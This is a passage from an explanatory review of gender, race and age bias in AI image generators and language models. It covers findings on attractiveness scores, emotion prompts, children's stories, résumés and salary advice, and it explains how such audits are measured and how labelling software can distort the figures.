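These checks rule out a constant preference for White faces, but the software could still score the polish of a generated picture higher on a White face than on a Black one. The calculation would then wrongly attribute that difference to the image generator.

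Lighter skin does not explain most of the gap. Alvero and colleagues adjusted the attractiveness scores for skin lightness, perceived age, facial fat, blur and 38 other features, such as hair and make-up. After this adjustment, 77 per cent of the White–Black gap remained on SCUT and 99 per cent on MEBeauty. The gap disappeared on CelebA/SwinFace, but that result is hard to interpret because the same software produced both the attractiveness score and the 38 features.

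#### Where people and software disagree

The automated scores correlated only moderately with the human ratings (0.48 to 0.61). SCUT, at 0.48, fell below the minimum of 0.50 that the researchers had set in advance. The measures also gave conflicting results on gender, with SCUT scoring men slightly higher than women and MEBeauty scoring women much higher.

Human and automated attractiveness ratings differed most for recent systems. Between Midjourney versions 6 and 8, the automated ratings of its faces moved closer to those of ordinary photographs, but in human ratings the gap grew from 0.97 to 1.62 points. Faces from Google's Nano Banana Pro scored below the photographs on average across the automated measures, but people rated them 0.37 points above the photographs. The software was trained on real photographs and may miss what makes newer synthetic faces appealing.

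For this reason, Alvero and colleagues rely on human ratings for claims about how attractive people find the faces, and use the software mainly to compare groups and systems. The racial gaps are very consistent in automated scores, but it is less certain how large they look to people. The human raters were also all American, and viewers elsewhere may have different standards.

### Words for moods and character

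An adjective in a prompt can change who appears as well as how they look. When Weinmann and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion XL for "a person", 56 of the 64 portraits showed women, but none did when they asked for "a competent person".

Emotion words in prompts have similarly large effects. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) generated 56,000 faces with eight downloadable models, four Western and four Chinese. They asked each model for 1,000 portraits of a person without naming an emotion, and 1,000 for each of six emotions. Software then estimated each face's age, gender and race.

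The researchers measured each shift as the share of faces that would have to change category to restore the mix from the neutral prompt. Averaged over models and over age, gender and race, this share was 17 per cent for "happy" and 48 per cent for "angry". Anger made the faces older, cutting the share aged 20 to 39 from 80 to 40 per cent and raising the share aged 40 to 59 from 8 to 54 per cent. Disgust had the most striking effect on race. The share of White faces rose from 49 to 81 per cent, and the share of Asian faces fell from 26 to 2 per cent.

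A scowl might make the software overestimate a young person's age. To check for such errors, Wei and colleagues generated faces with a stated age, gender and race for each emotion and compared the software's estimates with the prompts. The errors were too small to explain the shifts.

All four negative emotions also increased the share of men. Under the neutral prompt, men made up about 58 per cent of the faces, compared with 74 per cent for "sad" and 73 per cent for "fearful". The models seem to associate unpleasant feelings in general with older White men, rather than simply copying the common stereotype that links sadness and fear with women.

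The software also rated faces as less attractive, with the share in the lowest of three categories rising from 3 per cent for the neutral prompt to 46 per cent for "disgusted". This is weaker evidence of a stereotype, because a grimace could lower any face's score.

Words about character or circumstances produce more familiar stereotypes. AlDahoul and colleagues had Stable Diffusion XL generate 10,000 pictures for each of eight such words. None of the people pictured as terrorists were White, and Middle Eastern people were the largest group. Most of the criminals and poor people were Black, while White people dominated the pictures of winners and of beautiful or intelligent people. The beautiful people were mostly women and the intelligent ones mostly men.

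### Variety within a group

AlDahoul and colleagues measured how much Stable Diffusion XL's faces varied within each racial group. They used software to convert each face into a list of numbers, then compared the lists using cosine similarity, which gives higher scores to more similar faces, up to a maximum of 1. They calculated each face's average similarity to the other 999 in its group. The mean was 0.61 for Middle Eastern faces, the most uniform group, and 0.54 for Latino faces. After they trained the model further on more varied photographs, these figures fell to 0.41 and 0.39, so the original uniformity was avoidable.

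The researchers got the numbers from software they had trained to tell racial groups apart, so the software may be more sensitive to features that distinguish groups than to those that distinguish individuals. They based the description of Middle Eastern men as bearded and traditionally dressed on a small random sample they inspected by eye. In the same sample, the women had almost identical skin tones and also appeared to be wearing traditional clothes.

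Some groups can go missing in a way that separate counts of gender, race and age do not reveal. For the neutral prompt, Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew young people 97.4 per cent of the time, women 17.2 per cent and Black people 13.9 per cent. If these traits were independent, young Black women would make up

0.974 × 0.172 × 0.139 ≈ 2.3 per cent

of the faces. Wei and colleagues found 0.6 per cent. Four of the other models drew no young Black women at all, but those models hardly drew any Black people, so a simple count by race would have revealed the problem.

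## What stereotypes appear in generated text?

A text can leave a person's gender open more easily than a picture can. A language model writing a story about a surgeon can use "he", "she" or "they", or keep repeating "the surgeon". Audits of text therefore have to count characters with no stated gender as well as men and women. They also have more explicit description to examine, because a story or a reference letter can state that someone is ambitious or kind.

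### Who appears in animal stories

Stories about talking animals are a useful test of a model's defaults because the request contains no hint of gender, and developers have probably paid less attention to animals than to doctors or flight attendants. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) gave six language models the opening of a story in which an animal says it must go somewhere and then arrives, and had them continue it in up to three sentences.

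The researchers varied the animal (bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit), the place (farm, kitchen, river or store) and the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. They collected 50 stories for each combination, 23,800 in total. They used software to identify which pronouns referred to the animal, and its results closely matched their own labels for a sample of 200 stories.

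The animal was masculine in 40.6 per cent of the stories and feminine in 2.2 per cent (513 stories). In the other 57.2 per cent, the models wrote "it" or repeated the animal's name. The models almost never used "they". The table gives the results for each model and for people who completed a similar story. The last column, calculated from the two before it, is the feminine share of the animals that had a gender.

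| Writer | No gender (%) | Masculine (%) | Feminine (%) | Feminine share of gendered animals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3 | 11.5 | 3.2 | 22 |
| Mistral Medium | 71.9 | 27.9 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0 | 34.3 | 3.8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 57.0 | 40.2 | 2.8 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6 | 62.7 | 1.7 | 3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0 | 65.2 | 1.8 | 3 |
| All six models | 57.2 | 40.6 | 2.2 | 5 |
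| People | 46.7 | 39.9 | 13.4 | 25 |

GPT-5.1, the newer of the two OpenAI models, wrote far more masculine animals than GPT-4o and fewer feminine ones. More than half of the feminine animals were cats. There were 3,400 stories about each animal, but only 19 dogs and 8 bears were feminine. The setting made little difference, and the kitchen stories had slightly fewer feminine animals than the river stories.

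#### Comparing the models with people

The human figures come from an earlier survey by Walsh and journalists at *The Pudding*, an online magazine, in which 1,327 people completed the story. Finkley and colleagues conclude that the models were six times less likely than people to imagine a feminine animal. However, unlike the models' version of the task, the human version used only the river setting and began by mentioning a 1980s study of people's "predictive tendencies", to distract participants from the subject of gender. The participants were readers of the magazine who responded to an invitation, so they may not be typical of the public.

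A closer comparison uses only the models' river stories, of which 31.6 per cent had a masculine animal and 2.8 per cent a feminine one. On these figures, people were about five times as likely as the models to write a feminine animal and somewhat more likely to write a masculine one. The models wrote animals without a gender more often than people did. When the animal had a gender, it was feminine in 8 per cent of the models' stories and 25 per cent of people's.

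### Can avoiding gender erase women?

Finkley and colleagues argue that avoiding gender can itself add to bias. They suspect that developers teach models to avoid gender in ambiguous cases as a safeguard against stereotypes. This would happen in post-training, the later training that shapes a model's behaviour, often using human preferences. If models replace feminine characters with neutral ones more often than they replace masculine ones, a larger share of the characters who still have a gender will be male, even though a pig called "it" reinforces no stereotype by itself.

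In the river stories, people left 52.7 per cent of cats without a gender, while the models did so for 88.6 per cent. The pattern reversed for dogs: people left 43.3 per cent without a gender and the models 35.9 per cent. The models thus avoided gender more often for cats, which people were relatively willing to call "she", than for dogs, which were nearly always "he" when given a gender. A child who heard many of these stories would meet plenty of male heroes and hardly any female ones. Finkley and colleagues call this erasure, and they want developers to distribute genders more evenly among characters instead of suppressing gender. These stories cannot settle whether neutrality can ever be a fair ideal.

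The post-training explanation is still a hypothesis because, as Walsh told UW News in *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), most of these models can only be tested from the outside. Differences between models also complicate it. OLMo 3 avoided gender more than any other model, yet the animals it did gender were feminine almost as often as in the human stories. GPT-5.1 and Gemini avoided gender least and had some of the lowest shares of feminine characters. A model can therefore often avoid gender without making nearly all of its gendered characters male.

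Mistral Medium wrote only nine feminine animals in 4,200 stories, and all nine were cats. An audit that treated every neutral story as a success would miss this serious problem and make the model look like one of the fairest.

### More women in some jobs

Stories about people at work can have the opposite imbalance. Finkley and colleagues cite a study by Spillner in which ChatGPT's stories over-represented women in fields associated with women and in some associated with men. Finkley and colleagues suggest that this reversal may result from developers' efforts to avoid bias. Image generators, by contrast, mostly draw men in jobs associated with men.

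Stories with more women don't necessarily contain fewer stereotypes, as the title of a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues, *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, suggests. Mickel and colleagues found that a model still described women and men differently even when more women appeared in its outputs. Measuring those differences requires looking at the words around a character as well as the pronoun.

### Agency and communion

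Psychologists often describe gender stereotypes along two dimensions, agency and communion. Agency is the pursuit of one's own goals, and includes being assertive, independent and capable. Communion is concern for other people, and includes being warm, caring and cooperative. In the traditional stereotype, men have more agency and women have more communion. Both are desirable, so a text can be entirely complimentary and still follow the stereotype.

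Lucy and Bamman reported in 2021 that stories by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, mainly described feminine characters by their appearance and associated masculine characters with power. In *"Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model"* (2023), Wan and colleagues found a similar contrast in reference letters written by language models. *What's in a Name?* (Kaplan, Palitsky and colleagues, 2024) also reported experimental evidence of gender bias in ChatGPT's recommendation letters. Letters are more consequential than stories because, as *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) points out, a written recommendation goes with the candidate to the next decision-maker.

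#### Bedtime stories for daughters and sons

The largest recent study of agency and communion concerns children's stories. Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026), in *Once Upon a Bias*, asked 16 language models for bedtime stories of 100 to 200 words. Each prompt specified who was telling the story, which country the family came from, and whether the listener was a daughter or a son. There were 12 storytellers, such as a mother, grandfather or family doctor, and 35 countries. With five stories for each combination, the plan was

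16 models × 35 countries × 12 storytellers × 2 listeners × 5 stories = 67,200 stories.

After removing failed and refused outputs, the researchers had 62,873 outputs left. The prompts differed only in the word naming the listener and gave no information about what the child liked, so a consistent difference between the stories for daughters and sons must come from that word.

The researchers counted words from published lists of agency and communion terms. Agency words appeared 32.1 times per 1,000 words in stories for daughters and 34.9 times in stories for sons. Communion words appeared 49.3 times for daughters and 46.0 times for sons. After adjusting for the model, storyteller and country, the researchers estimated that stories for sons had 8.5 per cent more agency words and 6.7 per cent fewer communion words. Together these changes raise the ratio of agency words to communion words by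 about 16 per cent:

1.085 ÷ 0.933 ≈ 1.163.

The difference is too small to notice in any one story. A 150-word story for a son would average 5.2 agency words instead of 4.8, and 6.9 communion words instead of 7.4. But the balance leaned towards agency for sons in all 15 models with enough usable stories. For one of them, Mistral 7B, the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest shift, with a ratio about 49 per cent higher for sons. With all the models combined, the balance also leaned towards agency for sons for every storyteller and every country.

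Other word lists give a more detailed picture:

- Words for ability were 13.0 per cent more common in stories for sons, and words for assertiveness 18.9 per cent more common.
- Words for sociability were 14.4 per cent less common in stories for sons, and the gap was larger when a man told the story.
- Words for good moral character were 1.7 per cent more common in stories for sons, but words for bad moral character were 19.0 per cent more common.
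- Career words were more than twice as common in stories for sons, but all the stories together contained only 320 of them, too few to support much of a conclusion.

Models can reach a similar overall balance in different ways. GPT-4.1 used about the same amount of agency language for sons and daughters but less communion language for sons. Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, used more agency language for sons and about the same amount of communion language for both.

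These results come from counting words, and readers may not notice the same differences. Three reviewers compared 50 matched pairs of stories, and their judgments largely agreed. Their ratings of communion correlated fairly well with the word counts (0.67), but the correlation for agency was only 0.25, which could be due to chance. A character can act assertively without any of the listed words appearing, which is one of the general problems with measuring bias by counting words.

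The counts also cover every character in the story, and the child listening may not have the same gender as the hero. The study therefore shows that models write differently for girls and boys, but not that girls in the stories do less. It also did not compare the stories with ones that parents or authors wrote, so the models may be no more stereotyped than human storytellers.

#### Workplace texts in English and Hindi

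Most text audits use English. *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (Kumar, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) collected 23,400 short texts in the two languages from six models. Each prompt gave the model the role of a worker in India, such as a teacher preparing a lesson plan. Half of the 50 occupations were stereotypically male, such as carpenter, and half were stereotypically female, such as beautician. The prompts also varied the worker's gender and personality.

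The researchers wrote reference sentences from lists of male- and female-stereotyped words. They scored each sentence of a text by subtracting its similarity to the female-stereotyped sentences from its similarity to the male-stereotyped ones, much as Sun and colleagues scored videos. The text's overall score was the score of its most extreme sentence. When the prompt specified no personality, texts in both languages leaned towards male-stereotyped language, and in five of the six models the lean was generally stronger in Hindi. Kumar and colleagues suggest that culture may contribute, and so may Hindi grammar, in which verbs and adjectives change form according to gender.

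This overall lean is difficult to interpret because a work document might lean towards the male-stereotyped list simply by being about work. That list includes words such as "engineer" and "decisive", while the female-stereotyped list includes "caregiver" and "empathetic". Comparing prompts avoids much of this problem. Identifying the worker as a man shifted the language towards the male-stereotyped list, and identifying the worker as a woman shifted it the other way by a smaller amount.

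Personality sometimes mattered more than gender. Prompts about manipulative or callous traits, which psychologists call Machiavellianism and psychopathy, produced more male-stereotyped language. Prompts about agreeableness, honesty and conscientiousness did too, by similar amounts, although the study's summary contrasts socially desirable traits with the manipulative and callous ones. Openness and emotionality moved the language towards female stereotypes. These effects were stronger in English than in Hindi, even though the Hindi text had a greater gender lean to begin with.

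### Career suggestions

A model can also stereotype people when it suggests jobs for them. Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes*, tested this with GPT-5 in August and September 2025. They wrote profiles of 12 women and 12 men, all Italian graduates under 35, with matching ranges of experience. They submitted each profile three times and asked for a job, an industry and three adjectives describing the candidate.

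The suggested jobs and industries did not differ significantly by gender. Women received five suggestions in human resources and men received one, while men received six in operations and manufacturing and women received three. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance. With only 36 answers for each gender, the study could also have missed a real but moderate difference.

The adjectives differed more clearly. Women received 27 relational or emotional adjectives, such as "empathetic" and "supportive", compared with 11 for men. Men received 25 adjectives about leadership and influence, such as "ambitious", compared with 13 for women. The data included three answers about each profile, which are probably more alike than answers about different people, so the statistical test may overstate the certainty. The result still shows why an audit should examine descriptions separately,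 since a model can recommend similar jobs to women and men but describe their suitability differently.

A language model can also favour stereotypically male jobs equally for women and men. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a study of students writing with AI help, included career essays that a language model wrote without any instruction about gender. The model assigned jobs that people associate with men to 67.5 per cent of the women and the same share of the men, and almost never assigned jobs that people associate with women. Comparing the two groups would not reveal this strong default.

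Salary advice differs by gender. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) reports two experiments with candidates who had identical qualifications and experience. In the first, which used 6,000 requests, stating that the candidate was a man raised the recommended salary by an average of $2,408. The second used 80,000 requests and indicated gender only through the candidate's name. All four models recommended higher salaries for men, but the average gap ranged from $1,594 to $15,915 depending on the model. An average across models would therefore depend heavily on which ones the researchers included.

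*AI negotiation advice steers women toward caregiving benefits* (Wilson, 2026) reports on research in which models set lower salary targets for women and encouraged them to negotiate for caregiving benefits. *Detectan sexismo en ChatGPT con consejos laborales y salariales distintos* (Bustos, 2026) describes a report by the charity Plan International, which also found that ChatGPT's job and salary advice differed by the user's gender.

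### Invented careers in résumés

A model that writes a résumé from little information has to invent a career, including dates that reveal the person's age. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) investigated whether these invented details differ for women and men. The résumé test was the last part of a larger study, which found that women looked younger than men across nearly 1.4 million online images and videos. Nine language models also associated women with youth. In GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI model, occupations and social roles more strongly associated with men also tended to be more strongly associated with older age, with a correlation of 0.87 across 3,495 occupations and roles.

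The researchers then had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, write résumés for 54 occupations in June 2024. They used 16 women's names and 16 men's names, choosing names that were similar in popularity, ethnicity and the age they suggested. The model wrote 20 résumés for each name and occupation:

54 occupations × 32 names × 20 résumés = 34,560 résumés.

In résumés for the same occupation, ChatGPT made women 1.6 years younger than men on average, with graduation dates 1.3 years more recent and 0.92 years less relevant experience. When ChatGPT was given no name and had to state the gender of the applicant it invented, the men were still 1.3 years older than the women, so the age gap did not depend on the particular names.

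According to Guilbeault and colleagues, American census data show no systematic age difference between working women and men, so the age gap in generated résumés does not simply reflect the workforce. Image generators also made women look younger than men in almost every job that Chakraborty and colleagues examined. In a résumé, a younger woman may also have fewer years of work experience.

ChatGPT then scored the résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants received higher scores, and each extra year of age raised a man's score by about 0.04 points more than a woman's, or 1.2 points over 30 years. Older men received the highest scores, but young women scored higher than young men. An average difference between women and men would hide this, because the direction of the gender gap depends on age.

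#### Gendered wording without names

Removing names from a résumé may not hide the applicant's gender. In a November 2026 study in the journal *PNAS*, six language models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, with gender assigned at random in the prompts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), software could identify the intended gender of 81 per cent of the résumés even after the researchers removed direct references to gender, so the remaining wording must have differed between women and men.

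When models screened the résumés, the average gap between women and men was close to zero. The models disadvantaged women in some occupations where most workers are men and favoured them in some where most are women. Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor of AI at Toulouse Business School, told SMC España in *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) that these opposite effects may explain why earlier studies disagreed. In the most segregated occupations, the gap in scores was about 2.7 per cent. In occupations where fewer than 10 per cent of workers were women, a female candidate's chance of passing the first screening was 4.8 percentage points lower.

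### Less evidence on race

None of the large story and résumé studies above varied the race of the people in the text. Guilbeault and colleagues used names matched for ethnicity so that it would not affect the comparison, and all the candidates in Ullasci and colleagues' study were Italian. The bedtime-story study varied the family's country of origin, which is a poor substitute for race because a country contains people of many races. These studies therefore provide little evidence about whether, for example, a model describes Black and White women differently.

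An earlier study, *Marked Personas* (2023), did examine race and gender together. Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky had language models describe people from particular racial and gender groups, then identified the words that distinguished each group's descriptions. The models' descriptions contained more racial stereotypes than descriptions people had written for the same prompts. The method can detect flattering stereotypes as well as insults because it compares groups rather than relying on a list of offensive words.

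More recent evidence on generated stories is less extensive. Finkley and colleagues cite a study of bedtime stories in which the characters varied little in ethnicity or social background, even when the prompts specified different places. For *He's tinkering in his shed while she cries in the kitchen*, McKenna and Tshuma (2026) submitted 112 story prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot. They report that the stories contained familiar racial narratives, and that men had plans and ambitions while women had emotions and caring roles. The article is an opinion piece based on a small number of prompts, so it offers examples of these stereotypes but not a reliable estimate of how common they are.

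Researchers have collected much more data on how models rate applicants of different races. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* reports that, in an experiment with about 361,000 fictitious résumés, leading models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to detect bias in large language models* reports that models rated women and people of colour more favourably than White men. The findings agree about women but conflict about Black men. Neither shows what the models would write about these applicants, since a model could score two people equally but praise one as warm and the other as a leader.

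## How is the bias measured, and how reliable are the numbers?

To audit an image generator, researchers choose prompts, generate many pictures for each, label the perceived gender or race of the people shown, compare the mix with a reference distribution, and state the uncertainty. Text audits work similarly but measure words instead of faces. Choices at every step affect the result, and one popular program for labelling faces makes enough mistakes to cast doubt on some published figures.

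### An image audit, step by step

Gupta and Brown describe their comparison of four versions of Stable Diffusion in enough detail to follow each step. They chose 20 jobs, ten of which they classed as historically male and ten as historically female. They put each job into five templates that do not mention gender, including "a photo of a nurse", "a person working as a nurse" and "a headshot of a nurse". Each model then generated 20 pictures for each wording:

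4 models × 20 jobs × 5 wordings × 20 pictures = 8,000 pictures.

The researchers labelled the pictures with DeepFace, free software that estimates the gender and race of a face. It sorted every picture into "Man" or "Woman". One of the researchers also labelled a random sample of 50 pictures by eye and agreed with DeepFace on 48.

The reference distribution was the share of women in each job in American labour statistics for 2023. Matching prompts to official categories takes some judgment. The statistics have no category for babysitters, for example, so Gupta and Brown used childcare workers, 94 per cent of whom are women.

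### From counts to scores

The simplest score measures how far a job is from an even split:

distance from parity = |percentage of men − 50|.

It runs from 0 to 50 and ignores direction, so a job shown with 90 per cent men and one shown with 90 per cent women both score 40. A second score compares the pictures with real workers:

gap from workforce = percentage of women in the pictures − percentage of women in the job.

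Women are 74 per cent of American teachers but 17 per cent of the teachers Stable Diffusion 2.1 draws, so the gap is 17 − 74 = −57 percentage points. A third score, prompt sensitivity, is the standard deviation of the percentage of men across the five wordings. It is zero if every wording gives the same percentage.

The table shows Gupta and Brown's averages over the 20 jobs, with the models in order of release.

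| Model | Men in pictures (%) | Distance from parity | Gap from workforce | Prompt sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0 | 28.9 | −27.1 | 9.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3 | 31.5 | −27.6 | 12.0 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 81.0 | 32.5 | −31.2 | 12.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1 | 29.1 | −20.4 | 13.3 |

Whether the newest model is fairer than the oldest depends on the score used. The two models are almost equally far from parity, but the newest is about 7 points closer to the actual makeup of the workforce.

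The average gap from the workforce can hide opposite stereotypes because they cancel out, as they can in the overall shares of men in Contreras's test. Women make up about half the workers in these 20 jobs on average. A model that drew only women in the ten historically female jobs and only men in the other ten would therefore have an average gap close to zero, even though its average distance from parity would be 50 percentage points, the maximum.

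#### More than two groups

Race requires a score that can handle several groups. Wei and colleagues use total variation distance:

total variation distance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |share in the pictures − share in the reference|.

The result is the share of people who would have to change group for the pictures to match the reference. In *BAFIS*, for example, DALL-E 3's pictures for English prompts were 43.0 per cent White, 16.2 per cent Black, 17.3 per cent Asian and 23.5 per cent Indian. Compared with an even split of 25 per cent each, the distance is

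½ × (18.0 + 8.8 + 7.7 + 1.5) = 18 per cent.

The same calculation gives 62 per cent for FLUX.1-dev, whose pictures were 87 per cent White.

Another common score is entropy, which Hao and colleagues use to measure diversity:

entropy = −(the sum, over all groups, of share × log share).

Entropy is 1 for an even mix of groups and 0 when everyone belongs to one group, if the base of the logarithm is the number of groups. A set with 90 per cent men scores 0.47 and one with 99 per cent men scores 0.08. Entropy needs no outside statistics, but it gives all-male and all-female sets the same score.

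Wei and colleagues also report Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two distributions using the logarithm of the ratio between each group's shares. In the form they use, it becomes infinite if a group in the reference distribution never appears in the pictures. They therefore also report total variation distance and another measure, neither of which can exceed 1.

For pictures of several people, bias needs to be measured both across all the pictures and within each one, because the overall balance can be even while each picture shows people from only one group. Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, measured the racial balance of all the people drawn and the mix of race and gender within each picture. An earlier method of adjusting FLUX.1-dev brought the overall racial balance close to even, but it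 pushed everyone in a picture towards the same group. This lowered the average entropy within pictures, a measure of how mixed they are, from 0.52 to 0.29.

### What the margin of error covers

If a model draws men with a fixed probability, the usual 95 per cent margin of error for the observed share is

margin = 1.96 × √(share × (1 − share) ÷ number of pictures).

With 100 pictures, the margin of error is 9.8 percentage points for a share of 50 per cent, and 7.4 points for a share of 17 per cent, which was the proportion of women among the pictured teachers. Halving the margin takes four times as many pictures. Gupta and Brown tested 80 combinations of job and model, and 16 were too close to an even split for them to be confident which gender was in the majority.

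More complicated scores have no such simple formula, so researchers often use the bootstrap. They draw a new sample at random from their own results, allowing repeats, and recalculate the score. They do this many times to see how much the score varies. Wei and colleagues used the bootstrap with 1,000 faces per model and emotion, and nearly all their 95 per cent intervals for total variation distance were less than 0.03 wide.

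Chance also inflates prompt sensitivity. If a model drew 80 per cent men whatever the wording, the percentages observed with 20 pictures per wording would still have a standard deviation of about 9 points. The average of 9.6 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 could therefore be mostly chance, although 13.3 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium is harder to explain by chance. Gupta and Brown also report that wording matters more for historically female jobs. Some of that difference may also be chance, because the pictures of those jobs had more even mixes of men and women, and chance variation is greatest near an even split.

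### Two very different counts of nurses

All these calculations assume that the labels are correct. Gupta and Brown report that 40 per cent of the nurses drawn by Stable Diffusion XL were men. Vandewiele and colleagues, who labelled their pictures by hand, found none among 500 nurses from the same model, a difference too large to be due to chance.

Labelling errors are an obvious suspect. The software can report a man either because it labels a man correctly or because it mistakes a woman for a man, so

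observed male share = (true male share × share of men correctly labelled) + (true female share × share of women mislabelled).

If every nurse is a woman, the observed male share is the share of women whom the software mislabels as men. DeepFace would then have had to mislabel 40 per cent of the women to produce Gupta and Brown's figure.

One recent check suggests that DeepFace would not make so many mistakes. Sambandham and Schön generated 1,832 faces with a specified gender and race and tested three programs on them. DeepFace identified the gender correctly for 92.7 per cent of the faces, compared with 99.7 per cent for FairFace and 99.9 per cent for CLIP. They do not report accuracy for men and women separately. If half the faces were women and all of DeepFace's errors were on women, it would have mislabelled 2 × 7.3 = 14.6 per cent of the women. At that rate, a set of images showing only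 women would appear to be about 15 per cent male, far short of 40 per cent.

But Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) did report accuracy by gender in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, and DeepFace's errors on women were much larger. They generated faces with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5 Medium, specifying gender and race in the prompt. The table shows their results for prompts with no other description. The last column applies the formula above to a set of pictures of women only.

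| Software | Model that drew the faces | Men correctly labelled (%) | Women correctly labelled (%) | "Men" reported in an all-female set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFace | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 99.6 | 51.1 | 48.9 |
| DeepFace | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 100.0 | 76.5 | 23.5 |
| InsightFace | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 87.5 | 80.9 | 19.1 |
| InsightFace | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 89.8 | 83.0 | 17.0 |
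| FairFace | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 98.9 | 96.8 | 3.2 |
| FairFace | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 100.0 | 99.8 | 0.2 |

A label counted as correct if it matched the prompt, so some errors could have come from the image model drawing a man when the prompt asked for a woman. That cannot explain much of DeepFace's error rate, because FairFace labelled nearly all the same faces as women.

Mislabelling could account for all of Stable Diffusion XL's apparent male nurses, because the 40 per cent figure lies between the two error rates for DeepFace in the table. However, neither check used pictures from Stable Diffusion XL, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

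Gupta and Brown argue that labelling errors would have to be implausibly large to explain their main result, that 76.4 per cent of all the people pictured were men. Doh and colleagues' figures show that very large errors do occur. The manual check of 50 pictures is some evidence that the total is sound. If DeepFace had mislabelled nearly half the women throughout, the author would have disagreed with it on about 11 pictures instead of two. But a random sample of 50 pictures from 20 jobs contains only two or three nurses on average, so it is almost no help in detecting a problem with nurses in particular.

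#### Other possible explanations

The two studies differed in other ways that could also have contributed, although nobody has tested how much:

- Gupta and Brown generated pictures of 512 × 512 pixels, whereas Vandewiele and colleagues used 1,024 × 1,024, the size for which Stable Diffusion XL was designed. Smaller pictures may have distorted faces. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the two oldest models were designed for the smaller size and still produced 35 and 41 per cent "male" nurses.
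- Gupta and Brown used a DeepFace setting that returns a label even when the software finds no face. They report that every picture had a detected face, but with this setting a label alone does not prove that.
- Some of their prompts asked for a nurse at work. Such pictures could include a male patient or colleague, whom the software might label instead of the nurse. Vandewiele and colleagues asked for portraits and replaced any picture that showed both a man and a woman.
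- The different wordings may have led the model to draw some real male nurses.

Labelling the nurse pictures by hand would show how much of the difference comes from DeepFace. Gupta and Brown have not released the pictures, but they have published their settings and code, so another team could generate a similar set.

### Correcting for labelling errors

Auditors who know how often the software mislabels each group can turn the formula round:

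true male share = (observed male share − share of women mislabelled) ÷ (share of men correctly labelled − share of women mislabelled).

*On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (2023) found that software with high overall accuracy can give a seriously wrong estimate of the mix of groups in a model's output, because the error depends on the software's accuracy for each group. Testing on a balanced set can hide the problem. If software correctly labels 90 per cent of men and 90 per cent of women, its mistakes cancel out in an evenly mixed set, but it will report 10 per cent men in a set containing only women. The paper proposes a method called CLEAM, which gives a corrected estimate and a range.

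Applying the simple formula to the teachers shows how much difference a correction can make. DeepFace labelled 83 per cent of Stable Diffusion 2.1's teachers as men. With the error rates that Doh and colleagues found for that model, the corrected figure is

(83 − 48.9) ÷ (99.6 − 48.9) ≈ 67 per cent.

Women would then be 33 per cent of the teachers, and the gap from the workforce would shrink from −57 to −41 points. This correction is probably too large, because it gives a male share below zero when applied to the same model's nurses. DeepFace must therefore have made fewer mistakes on Gupta and Brown's pictures than on Doh and colleagues'. Even so, the possible shift of 16 points is more than twice the 7.4-point margin of error, which covers only random sampling variation.

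The conclusion that the model drew too few female teachers holds either way. Gupta and Brown also report that men made up 57.6 per cent of the pictures for the ten historically female jobs, which would mean that the models reversed the real majority. This finding is less secure, because a true male share of 45 per cent would be enough to produce that figure if DeepFace mislabelled 23.5 per cent of women, the lower of the two rates in the table.

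Labelling errors can also create patterns that look like stereotypes in the image model. With faces from Stable Diffusion 2.1, DeepFace recognised 68.7 per cent of "happy" women but only 11.3 per cent of "unhappy" ones. With no emotion specified, it recognised 56.0 per cent of White women and 32.5 per cent of Black women. An audit using DeepFace could therefore conclude that the model tends to draw men when asked for sad people, or that it rarely draws Black women, when the labelling is at fault. Wei and colleagues did find more men among sad faces, but they had checked the software they used, FairFace, for such errors.

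### Labelling race

Software is generally less accurate at classifying race than gender. In Sambandham and Schön's check, which used only four racial groups (White, Black, Asian and Indian), FairFace classified race correctly for 95.7 per cent of faces and DeepFace for 87.7 per cent.

Finer racial categories are less reliable. Wei and colleagues planned to count Latino and Indian faces separately, but FairFace confused them too often with other groups. The 19 people they asked to label faces identified White, Black and Asian faces correctly 89 to 97 per cent of the time but frequently confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces with one another. The researchers therefore combined those three groups as "Others", which means their results cannot show whether a model omits any one of them. Gupta and Brown did use the finer categories, and their classifier, DeepFace, labelled 8.9 per cent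 of their pictures Middle Eastern, 6.0 per cent Latino and 0.7 per cent Indian. Those figures deserve much less confidence than the 59.1 per cent it labelled White.

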